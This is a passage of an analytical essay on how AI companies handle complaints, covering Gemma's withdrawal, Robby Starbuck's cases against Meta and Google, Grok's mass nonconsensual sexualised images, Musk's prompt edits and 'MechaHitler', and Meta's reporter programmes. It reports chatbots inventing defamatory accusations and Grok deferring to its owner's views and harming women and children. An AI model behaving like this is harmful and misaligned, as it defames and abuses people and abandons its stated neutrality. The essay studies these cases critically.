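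The announcement did not mention Senator Marsha Blackburn, but her second letter adds to the evidence that Google was responding to her. According to her office, Google told her that removing Gemma from AI Studio sufficiently reduced the risk. If so, Google offered the withdrawal as an answer to her complaint. That is stronger evidence than the timing, but it is not an admission that the complaint caused the withdrawal.

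Nothing in her letter suggests that anyone else had received the false answer before she publicised it. She still has a good claim to a correction, because she shouldn't have to wait until a voter or an employer asks the same question. But the withdrawal didn't correct the model. Developers kept their access, and many had already copied the model's weights into their own products. Her office puts the number of downloads at more than 200 million. Google can't recall those copies, so they can't be corrected until developers adopt a better version.

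Blackburn's claim about bias needed different evidence. Suppose a tester asks Gemma the same question about 50 Republican and 50 Democratic senators. If it invents accusations against 20 of each, Google has a serious fault to fix, but not a political one, whereas 20 Republicans and 4 Democrats would support her claim. Her own experience would be the same in both cases, so Google can't use it to determine whether the fault is political.

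She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and concluded that the harm resulted from Google's choices. Gemini's answer suggests that Google can reduce the risk, though one good answer doesn't show by how much.

### What Meta gave Robby Starbuck

Starbuck had complained to Meta before he sued Google. In August 2024, he was campaigning against Harley-Davidson's diversity policies when a dealership posted a screenshot in which Meta AI said he had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. He says he was in Tennessee that day. *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025) reports that he contacted Meta's executives and lawyers and asked the company to retract the claims, find the cause, add safeguards and tell users what it was doing. His suit alleges that Meta left the false statements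 up for months and then removed his name from the chatbot's written answers.

This was much the same remedy that Hood got, but it failed in a different way. Starbuck said that Meta AI still showed news stories that named him, and that users could then ask about him. He sued in April 2025 for more than $5 million. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised publicly for the results and for a fix that "didn't address the underlying problem".

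Until then, Starbuck had asked for a correction and a general fix, and he was right to ask for both. But under the settlement in August 2025, he became a consultant to Meta's Product Policy team, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. In a joint statement, he and Meta said they had resolved the matter to their "mutual satisfaction". They said Meta had made "tremendous strides" on accuracy and on ideological and political bias since engaging with him, and that they would keep working together on bias and hallucinations. Duffy reported in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that Meta would not say whether it was paying him or whether it had other advisers of this kind.

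Meta announced the role as part of the settlement, so his complaint clearly led to it. His effect on the model is much less certain. The statement describes improvements made after Meta began talking to him, but it doesn't attribute them to him or identify any change that an outsider could test.

Attitude reported that LGBTQ+ advocacy groups widely criticised the appointment. Starbuck was known for pressing companies to drop diversity programmes and support for Pride marches, and he now had a say in how a chatbot with a reported billion monthly users handles disputed social questions. He described himself as a voice for conservatives. Other critics doubt that there is a bias against conservatives to correct. *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, a New Republic article that is not about Starbuck, argues that conservatives have for years used complaints of bias to frighten technology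 companies into concessions. It cites a 2021 review by New York University researchers that found no reliable evidence of animus against conservatives at social networks.

The arrangement has a reasonable defence. Starbuck had found a real failure and shown that Meta's first attempt to fix it didn't work. A person whom a model has defamed has a strong motive to keep checking it. Meta had said in April 2025 that leading language models had historically leaned left on political topics. If Meta was right, a conservative might notice slanted answers that Meta's own staff would miss. Starbuck told Fox that he wanted no American, whatever their politics, to face ideological bias. Meta also kept the power to reject his advice.

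That defence works well for hallucinations, because correcting them protects Starbuck's opponents as much as his allies. It works less well for bias. The false claim about the riot showed that Meta AI could be wrong about him, but it wasn't evidence that the model leaned left on taxes or abortion. If Meta wanted conservative reviewers, it could have recruited several who had not sued it, along with people who disagreed with them. Because Starbuck's role came with the end of his lawsuit, users can't tell whether Meta wanted his advice or wanted him to stop suing. Meta could have removed some of that doubt by naming its other advisers and publishing what he recommended and how it responded.

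The law hadn't required Meta to go this far. *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* notes that, as of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

### Why Google's response was different

Starbuck's dispute with Google began earlier and went worse for him. The court's opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) sets out his allegations. In December 2023 he posted on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was falsely connecting him with a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He sent two notices to Google's legal department in the summer of 2025. Between August and October, he says, Google's AI tools produced 22 more false statements, including that he had shot a man and that several women had accused him of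 sexual assault.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*). Much the same was true of Blackburn, who had typed a leading question herself and whose letter identified no other reader. Google withdrew Gemma about a day after she complained, while Starbuck was still complaining almost two years after his first post.

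This is a fairer comparison than most, since the company and the kind of fault are the same, but it doesn't prove that her office made the difference. His allegations remain unproven and mostly concern other products, which would have cost Google far more to withdraw than one model for developers on one website. Her letter also arrived eight days after his lawsuit and one day after a public hearing, so Google may have been responding to all three.

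In July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's suit. As a public figure, Starbuck must prove "actual malice", meaning that those responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Adams noted that courts have allowed a refusal to retract a false statement as evidence of actual malice. At this stage the court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether he could conceivably win, so the ruling doesn't find that Google defamed anyone. But it supports the idea that a complaint changes a company's position. Google already knew that its models sometimes invented things, and if Starbuck's account is right, it learned from him what they were inventing and about whom.

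A person can have a good claim to a correction and still lose in court. Walters, the radio host, lost his case against OpenAI in Georgia, partly because the evidence didn't show that a reasonable reader would have believed what ChatGPT wrote about him. That doesn't justify letting ChatGPT keep repeating the statement, even though it was a reason to deny him damages.

Starbuck's suit also shows why a company should check what a harmed person believes about the scale and cause of a fault. He alleges that Google's AI admitted to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and to a deliberate bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams let both allegations stand for now because they might conceivably be true. An engineer should give them almost no weight and check Google's logs instead, since a chatbot that invents criminal records can just as easily invent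 its own usage figures.

### The people in Grok's pictures

Just before midnight on New Year's Eve 2025, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph on X of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw strangers asking Grok, which has its own account on X, to put her in a bikini. She assumed it would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating. When she protested on X, copycats asked Grok for more explicit ones, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026).

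Yukari was one of many people affected. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the total, an average of 200,000 a day, were sexualised images of women.

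The Center for Countering Digital Hate used a broader definition and a random sample of 20,000 images. It estimated about three million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children. The estimate for children rests on 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction.

Child safety and civil society groups had warned xAI in a letter the previous August that it was one small step from unleashing a flood of nonconsensual deepfakes. When such images spread, xAI answered Reuters' questions with the words "Legacy Media Lies", and Elon Musk posted laughing emojis about the bikini pictures. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January, Grok's account had posted that there were "lapses in safeguards" and that a fix was urgent. A chatbot's post isn't necessarily a statement by its developer,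 and no restriction followed for several days.

Governments acted sooner. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) gives the dates for Ofcom, the British regulator, and the Associated Press describes the wider backlash and the block X announced mid-month.

| Date in January 2026 | Complaints and government action | Restrictions on Grok's account on X |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Women protest on X; French ministers report X to prosecutors; India's IT ministry writes to X | None |
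| 5 | Ofcom contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January for an explanation | None |
| 8 | | Only paying users can create images |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | No user can have it edit real people into revealing clothing |

Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, noticed some changes before X announced them. In the days before 14 January, it found that Grok was refusing more image requests or answering them with tamer pictures, even for paying users, according to Gold's *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry*. The timing suggests that the outcry as a whole contributed to these changes, and xAI's promise to block content wherever local law forbids it suggests that governments in particular had an influence. There is no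 evidence that any one woman's complaint led to a restriction.

The first limit came six days after 2 January and the block came after twelve, whereas Blackburn waited about one day. At the average rate, Grok posted about 1.2 million sexualised images of women in those six days. Most of the people in them probably had far less access to a company than a senator does. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes an earlier sample of Grok's images in which software recognised public figures in only 6%.

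Rank does not explain the whole difference. Google and xAI are different companies, and the head of xAI was joking about the pictures. Google gave up very little by removing a developers' model from a website, whereas X's head of product announced on 6 January that the platform had just had its highest engagement ever. xAI also had a harder technical job, because a filter has to distinguish a swimwear advertisement from a stranger's holiday photograph. The women also arguably had more power behind them than Blackburn did, because several governments supported them, yet they waited longer.

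A good filter was technically difficult and took time to build, but that doesn't explain why xAI left image editing on in the meantime. Suspending the feature would have deprived users of some harmless entertainment for a week or two, which is a small loss compared with the abuse of women and children on this scale. Anyone who opened the site could find a reproducible example.

The case also shows a limit of individual correction. A company can correct what a model says about one mayor, but it can't fairly ask women to report pictures of themselves one at a time when strangers are making 200,000 a day, many of the women don't know about them, and those who protest publicly attract more abuse. The company could respect each woman's claim only by fixing the fault for everyone.

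xAI's fix had gaps. On 22 January, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's account was still putting women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that users of its separate app and website could still generate sexual content in private. Ofcom says that the company restricted images of real people there too at around the time the investigation opened, after Ofcom had contacted it. Reuters nevertheless found Grok sexualising people even when users told it that they had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). In October 2026, Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law.

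By then the company had also stopped people in Britain from using Grok to make or view pornography, including images of invented people. Yukari's experience shows that Grok should not undress people without their consent, but not whether this broader rule is right. Applying it to invented characters raises the same questions as ChatGPT's erotic chats did. Ofcom sought the restriction to protect children, under a law that Parliament had passed, which is a better basis for it than any one victim's wishes.

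## Capture by well-connected reporters

Women whose photographs Grok had sexualised waited almost two weeks for X to block such requests. The year before, Elon Musk, who owns Grok's developer, xAI, disliked one of the chatbot's political answers. He promised to fix it by morning, and the answer changed. The comparison is partly unfair, because rewriting a line of a system prompt is much easier than building an image filter. But it suggests that a complaint about Grok fares better if Musk sees it and agrees with it. When a few people's access or power steadily bends a company's decisions towards their interests, they have captured its decision process. It is harder to say whether anyone captured xAI's, partly because Musk was already in charge.

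### What capture means

The idea of capture comes from the study of regulation. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries obtain regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. On this theory, an airline regulator that keeps new airlines out is working for the airlines already in the market. Stigler also thought that researchers should deduce a policy's real purpose from its effects, by finding out who gained and who lost.

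Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this makes capture far too easy to find. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some. Changes to a chatbot also have winners, since whenever a company shortens its model's replies, somebody has been demanding shorter ones.

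They define capture more strictly, as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

- give an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the special interest;
- show that the special interest meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

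This is a demanding test. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline business, comes closest to passing it, and they doubt that the evidence is complete even in that case. They write mostly about capture by businesses, but they accept that a trade union or an activist group could capture a regulator too.

The public interest is the hardest part to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking at the purposes that legislators have written into law. No legislature has written a purpose for most of what a chatbot does, but a company's published rules can serve a similar function. A critic can compare a change with rules that the company published before anyone complained. Those rules may be bad, but using them stops critics from calling a change capture just because they dislike it.

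Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public still gains from the regulation, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. Suppose an escalation channel prevents 100 units of harm a year, but favours to insiders who use it cause 30 units of harm to other users. That is weak capture. Closing the channel would lose a net benefit of 70 units, so the company should try to stop the favours and keep the channel.

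### What would count as evidence

Capture takes more than a single success, however well connected the reporter. Google's withdrawal of Gemma after Senator Blackburn's letter was one decision about one product. Robby Starbuck's settlement with Meta is closer to capture because it gave him a continuing advisory role, but to call it that, outsiders would need to see his advice repeatedly pull Meta's model away from the company's stated policy.

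Honest persuasion isn't capture either, even if it succeeds often. A red-teamer might get a company to make 30 changes in a year by sending evidence that its staff could check. If the same evidence from a stranger would have had the same effect, the company is responding to the evidence.

To find out whether it would, someone has to compare similar reports from different senders. Suppose an auditor finds 40 pairs of reports about equally serious and equally well-documented flaws, with one report in each pair from a friend of an executive and the other from a stranger. The company treated 25 pairs alike. In the other 15, the friend got the better response 13 times. If the sender made no difference, the friend would come out ahead in about half of those 15 pairs, and the probability of 13 or more would be

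(105 + 15 + 1) / 2^15 = 121 / 32,768 ≈ 0.4%.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. With only one pair, chance would be a plausible explanation, so an anecdote about a senator and a nurse can illustrate favouritism but can't prove it.

Favouritism alone doesn't establish capture. If a company corrects a dangerous dose in its model's answers sooner because a friend reported it, it treats strangers unfairly, but the correction is right for everyone. To establish capture, an auditor would also have to show that friends' requests moved the model away from the company's own standard. Only the company has the records to show this properly, though outsiders could test for favouritism by reporting the same genuine flaw under different names.

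### Musk's complaints about Grok

No outsider has published a comparison like this for an AI company. The closest equivalent is an unusually public series of complaints about Grok's politics. Anyone on X can tag the chatbot in a post and get a public answer, so people who dislike an answer can complain where Musk might see it. He often replies himself, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. When the commentator Jordan Peterson complained about "woke" answers, Musk told him the problem was that Grok had learned from an internet full of "woke nonsense", TechCentral reported.

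In June 2025, Grok said that violence by right-wing Americans tended to be deadlier than violence by left-wing Americans. A user objected that the chatbot was too progressive. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. It also notes that several studies support Grok's claim. Gold adds in *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot* that Grok had cited government data.

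Musk then asked X users for "divisive facts" to train the next version on. Anybody could answer, so this was in one sense more open than a private message to the owner. But an open invitation doesn't produce good evidence unless somebody checks the replies. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found that the replies to Musk included claims that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

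Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI rewrote Grok's system prompt. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the new prompt instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views that it could substantiate. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI suspended Grok's replies that evening.

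xAI attributed Grok's behavior to old instructions, not to the new one that many accounts treat as the cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces its explanation that a code update on the night of 7 July accidentally restored the old instructions and was live for 16 hours. After experiments to isolate the harmful lines, xAI blamed ones that told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct" and to match the tone of the post it was answering. If xAI is right, an extremist's post could draw an extremist reply. But Willison noticed that the first of those lines did not appear in the prompt history xAI had published. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the weekend's edit contributed, although xAI did withdraw it for a while.

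The clearest link between Musk's displeasure and a new answer involves a user's question about the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk called this an "idiotic response", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025), and said he would fix it by morning. Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a long-standing concern of Musk's, as WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts. A chatbot can answer the same question differently by chance, but chance is a poor explanation here because Musk had promised a fix, the answer changed overnight, and the new one matched his own opinion.

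### Rebuilding old versions of Grok

Individual answers can't show whether Grok's politics changed in general, so The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to several versions of the chatbot. The reporters used Grok's programming interface to ask each question under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. They could then see how xAI's edits had changed the answers without having tested Grok on the day of each edit. They analysed thousands of answers.

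Under the 16 May prompt, Grok avoided saying whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 6 July prompt, it said data suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents. heise online reports that the first update after the Hitler posts moved Grok's answers well to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. On 11 July, xAI told Grok to be more independent and not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as mainstream media. Grok had said on 8 July that the number of genders was potentially infinite, but now called the idea "subjective fluff". On 15 July, xAI again allowed politically incorrect answers.

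FlowingData reports that by 11 July, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. They had moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. That is at least 21 questions to the right and about 14 to the left. According to Gold's source, Musk's advisers had told him in June that Grok "can't just be molded" to his views. These results support that claim, since an instruction to distrust the media doesn't specify a position on abortion.

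The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without the editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is the best evidence that the slant came from xAI's instructions and not from Grok's training text.

Later research makes that more believable. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including Grok 4.3, a 70-question political test with each of 12 ideological prompts and with none. The prompt accounted for about 88% of the variation in answers on economics and 93% on social questions, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3%. The first two figures are high partly because the researchers chose prompts that ranged from moderate to extreme. A line about the media would have a much smaller effect,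 but whoever writes a system prompt has great power over a model's politics.

The Times' method can only rebuild versions of Grok whose prompts are available, and the lines that xAI blamed for the Hitler posts were missing from the company's published history. Grok's public replies also depend on the posts around them, which a survey question leaves out. Rebuilding a version also doesn't show why xAI edited the prompt. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in July that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes. Musk had publicly promised some of them, but 19 days passed between his complaint about political violence and the prompt of 6 July, so that connection is much weaker than the overnight one.

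Such tests have since become harder. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3's answers in February 2026 with Grok 4.3's in July. Grok 3 took a position on abortion in at most 8% of its first answers, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of users who presented themselves as strongly liberal. The comparison does not show whether xAI intended this change, and nobody can repeat the test because Grok 3 is no longer available.

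### Can an owner capture his own company?

Musk did not capture xAI in Carpenter and Moss's sense of the word. Capture requires an outsider who sways someone else's decisions, and Musk had the authority to make these decisions himself. Similarly, a newspaper owner who tells the editors to support a party hasn't captured the newspaper. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) notes that researchers have traced media bias both to what readers want and to what owners choose.

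Legal authority doesn't make the changes legitimate, though, and it matters whether the owner is open about them. xAI advertised its editorial choice for Grok 4.20, a later version, calling it "the only non-woke AI in existence", according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. This warns people who choose that chatbot about its slant, but the same statement promised "maximum truth", so they could still mistake the slant for fact. xAI was promising something different in 2025, when the deployed prompt for Grok 4 told the model to pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on subjective political questions. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces that prompt, and critics can hold the changes to the standard it set.

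A defender of Musk could say that the changes brought Grok closer to that standard. Most earlier tests that Bućan and colleagues review place language models left of centre. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* asked Americans to judge how the main models available by late summer 2025 answered contentious questions, and Grok came out as the most left-wing. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average. If Grok started out on the left, moving it to the right could make it more neutral.

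This is a serious argument about the overall direction, though the evidence on Grok's original leaning is mixed, since the Times found the version without editorial instructions fairly neutral. The argument gives much less support for changing the two particular answers that Musk attacked, and on those questions xAI departed from its own standard. Which side's violence has killed more people is mostly a factual question, and several studies supported the answer he called false. The greatest threat to Western civilisation is a matter of opinion, and a non-partisan model would set out several views instead of replacing one view with its owner's.

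Staff can also serve an owner's interests without being asked. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's instructions included a line to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said that an employee had added the line thinking it would help, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out. Ordinary users got a quick correction, perhaps because nobody at xAI could defend the line in public.

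The model itself could also defer to the owner's views. When users asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts about it, although its prompt did not tell it to. Willison thinks Grok inferred whose opinion to give from the facts that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI said this was not its desired policy and told Grok to rely on its own analysis.

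### What the complaining users added

Even if Musk already held these views, the users who complained had some influence, because they chose which answers he saw. Nobody can read all of Grok's answers, so an owner who corrects the ones that annoy him depends on other people to find them.

Well-connected reporters can slant a model even if every complaint is accurate, every correction is right, and nobody asks for special treatment. Suppose Grok has 100 answers that wrongly favour the left and 100 that wrongly favour the right. The users who get Musk's attention are mostly conservatives, and they point out 40 of the first kind and 5 of the second. xAI corrects all 45. The errors were evenly balanced before, but now 95 favour the right and 60 favour the left. xAI could avoid this by testing similar questions from both sides whenever it corrects an answer.

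*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* cites a finding that Wikipedia articles show less bias the more often people revise them, presumably because editors with different views catch different mistakes. Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, has not reviewed users' edits since about April 2026, so it has lost even its formal route for such corrections.

Sharing Musk's politics didn't guarantee that a complaint would change Grok. Brazilian conservatives have repeatedly told him that Grok favours the left-wing Workers' Party and asked for updates. In January 2026, Último Segundo's *Polêmica* (2026) described their anger at another of Grok's answers but reported no change resulting from their complaints. Too few complaints are documented to tell whether Musk preferred American complainants, cared less about Brazilian politics or just didn't see the posts.

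A model can also lean one way without anybody complaining. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (October 2026) described a study in which Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of nearly 500 American races. When the researchers cut off its access to the web, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, which suggests that the sources it found strongly influenced its recommendations. They also found that some queries contained extra instructions that users could not see. A slant like this would benefit Republicans whatever its cause, which shows why Carpenter and Moss refuse to infer capture from who gains.

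The changes to Grok in 2025 are therefore better evidence that an owner abandoned a promise of neutrality than that outsiders captured a company. The case for capture would be stronger if someone without authority, such as an investor or a celebrity, repeatedly got answers changed against the company's stated policy when others with equally good reports could not.

### Meta's lists of important users

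Social networks have run formal systems for people they consider important, and outsiders have reviewed two of Meta's in detail. The first, cross-check, protects users from enforcement. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal revealed that it covered millions of accounts and exempted high-profile people from some or all of Facebook's rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta’s Cross-Check Program*. Meta then asked its Oversight Board for an opinion, which the board published in December 2022.

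Cross-check had the sensible purpose of reducing mistaken removals. Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day. If Meta's systems flagged a post by someone on the cross-check list, Meta left the post up until staff had reviewed it again, instead of removing it at once as it would for most people. These reviews took more than five days on average, and in that time a harmful post could reach most of the people who would ever see it.

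The Oversight Board found that Meta had chosen the users on its cross-check list largely for business reasons. Meta had clear criteria for including business partners and government leaders, but journalists and civil society groups had less clear ways to get on the list. Listed users' posts were also more likely to reach reviewers who could apply all of Meta's rules, including exceptions. Meta gave the board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check made decisions more accurate. Without that information, Meta could not show that the programme was correcting mistakes rather than just favouring listed users.

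In its 32 recommendations, the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish its criteria for protecting users, let people who met them apply, and review posts that mattered for human rights separately from those of business partners. It also recommended that commercially important users who often broke the rules lose their protection. An AI company could apply the same principles to a list of priority reporters. If investors and large customers share a queue with nurses, the company will be tempted to serve the investors and customers first.

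### Trusted partners whom Meta ignored

Meta's Trusted Partner programme was closer to an escalation channel for reports, and its members had much less power than the people on the cross-check list. By February 2023 it had 465 organisations in 122 countries, which used a special channel to warn Meta about death threats, incitement, hacked accounts and similar dangers. They sent about 1,000 reports a month, or roughly two each. Internews, a nonprofit that supports independent media and belongs to the programme, surveyed and interviewed 24 of the partners for its review, *Safety at Stake* (2023).

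Many of them found that their privileged status helped very little. Almost all had waited more than a month for some replies, and almost all had sent reports that got only an automatic acknowledgement. Internews itself waited 232 days for a decision on posts that it considered incitement against LGBT people. One partner warned Meta about posts falsely linking a man to the Islamic State group. Meta replied that the posts broke no rules, and removed them only after the man was killed and the partner sent a news report of his death.

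Outside Ukraine, the partners who did best messaged people they knew at Meta on WhatsApp or Signal. Some partners were refused through the official channel, then sent the same report to a personal contact who got the decision reversed. Another partner got very poor responses until Meta appointed a new contact for its country. Replies then came faster, and Meta acted on more of its reports.

These comparisons are better than any in the Grok case because the same organisation sent the same report, or the same kinds of report, and mainly the recipient changed. They are strong evidence of unequal access but not of capture, since the partners were asking Meta to enforce its own rules against threats and lies, and a reversed decision may well have been right. The people who lost out were those who faced similar threats but whose local organisation didn't know anybody at Meta.

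How quickly Meta replied also depended on where a partner was. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian partners usually got a reply within 72 hours. Ethiopian partners who reported similar threats during the war in Tigray regularly waited weeks or months. Ukrainian partners had not had such quick replies before the invasion, so the speed of replies seems to reflect how much staff and attention Meta gave a country more than how reliable its partners were.

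Meta objected that 24 partners were too few to give an accurate picture. Internews had also found them through its own contacts, and people with complaints may have been more willing to take part. But Meta had declined to tell its other partners about the review or to release its average response times, which would have settled much of the argument. It said it generally expected to deal with reports within one to five days.

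Meta also told Internews that listening to partners did not mean revising its policies after every piece of feedback. That is a fair limit on what reporters can demand, but it doesn't excuse failing to reply. A company that invites organisations to report urgent dangers and then doesn't answer may leave them worse off than if it had never asked, because they could have used the time spent on reports to warn people in some other way.

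### Earning priority through accuracy

The best defence of privileged reporters is that some of them have earned faster review by being right before. This defence works only if the company knows how accurate each reporter has been, and the company needs to avoid reading too much into a short record.

One way to do this is to start everyone at the average and let results move the estimate. If 5% of reports are genuine in general, the company can treat each reporter as if they had already sent 20 reports, one of them genuine:

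estimated accuracy = (1 + confirmed reports) / (20 + checked reports).

| Reporter's record | Estimated chance that the next report is genuine |
|---|---|
| No reports yet | 5% |
| 2 confirmed out of 2 checked | 14% |
| 45 confirmed out of 60 checked | 58% |

The earlier rule for acting on uncertain reports would let the company restrict the model on the veteran's report alone if the harm averted would be more than about three-quarters of the harm done by a needless restriction. For the newcomer with no record, the harm averted would have to be more than 19 times the harm done by a needless restriction. So a reporter's accuracy can justify a faster temporary measure as well as a quicker reading of the report.

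The veteran's advantage matters little if the company has time to test the report. In the earlier example, a successful rerun of the prompt raised an unknown reporter's chance of being right from 5% to 49%. The veteran's record of 60 reports is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one successful rerun, which might take an afternoon.

A company can easily underestimate strangers' accuracy if it checks few of their reports. Suppose trusted reporters and strangers each send 100 reports, and 30 in each group are genuine. Staff check every report from the trusted group and confirm 30, but check only 10 from strangers and confirm 3. If they divide by the number of reports sent, the trusted group looks ten times as accurate, and staff will feel justified in ignoring strangers even more. Dividing by the number checked gives 30% for both groups. For a fair comparison, the company has to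 check a random sample of strangers' reports, which also gives newcomers a way to build a record.

The record should therefore cover every report, including those that staff rejected or never opened. The people who check a report shouldn't know who sent it, and they should record whether it was true, not whether the company acted on it. Someone who told Musk only what he already believed might have an excellent record of getting changes made, and so might a partner with a friend at Meta. The company should also keep separate records for different subjects, because finding jailbreaks doesn't make someone reliable about medicine.

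A trusted reporter's opinion, even after a long and accurate record, should count for no more than anyone else's on questions of value, such as whether a chatbot should name low fertility or misinformation as the greatest threat to civilisation.

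## Accountability for changes that follow a report

When a trusted reporter turns out to be wrong, the company trusts that reporter a little less. Someone should also be accountable to the users, who may have lost a useful answer for weeks and in most cases will never find out why.

A person or company is accountable when someone else can demand reasons for what they did and impose consequences if the reasons are bad. Either power alone doesn't achieve much. OpenAI explained at length the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but it chose what to explain, and no user could have made it say more. A user who cancels a subscription imposes a very small consequence and still doesn't learn why the answers changed. A regulator that can demand documents and fine the company has both powers.

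### Who answers for what

Reporters should be accountable for what only they know. A red-teamer who says that a jailbreak worked should say how many attempts it took, and one who works for a competitor should disclose that. An honest mistake isn't misconduct, and if companies punished it, a pharmacist with one alarming transcript would keep quiet until she had proof. Companies should penalize people who invent evidence, hide a conflict of interest or keep sending claims they haven't checked, and it is usually enough to stop giving their reports priority.

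The developer should answer for the decision, including whether to believe the reporter, because it can rerun the prompt, search its logs and ask other people, and nobody else can change the model. If the developer made a change because an expert told it to, that explains the decision but doesn't justify it.

If reporters can only raise an issue, it matters little that they answer to nobody. Anyone may phone the fire brigade, because the brigade looks for a fire before it breaks down doors. Similarly, if a company tests a report before acting on it, a mistaken one wastes an afternoon of testing. Mistakes affect users more if the reporter can trigger a temporary measure. Ten mistaken reports a year, each followed by a three-day restriction, would deprive users of something for a total of a month. And if the reporter settles the lasting rule, a mistake lasts until that person changes their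 mind, and users have nobody from whom they can demand reasons.

A company should therefore ask more of reporters who have more power. A reporter need only be honest to get a hearing. Someone whose word alone can trigger a restriction should also have a record that others can inspect, and should lose that power if the record is bad. If a company always accepts an adviser's recommendations, the adviser is making the company's decisions without having to explain them. This is one reason Meta should have said whether it was paying Robby Starbuck.

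### What the safeguards prevent and cost

Independent reproduction means that people with no stake in the report, and preferably no knowledge of who sent it, try to make the failure happen again. It guards against fabricated reports and against staff who see what they expect to see. In the earlier example, one successful rerun raised the probability that a report was genuine from 5% to 49%. If a second team succeeds, the odds rise by a further factor of 18 (0.90 / 0.05), and the probability reaches about 94%. That holds only if the two teams make their mistakes independently. The second result adds nothing if, for example, both teams forget to switch on the product's filters.

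A second test takes time and shows a dangerous prompt to more people. Sometimes outsiders can't run one. Longpre and colleagues note that merely possessing sexual images of children, real or synthetic, may be a crime, and that few reporting systems warn people about this. Their form asks about such material at the start and directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of accepting the material.

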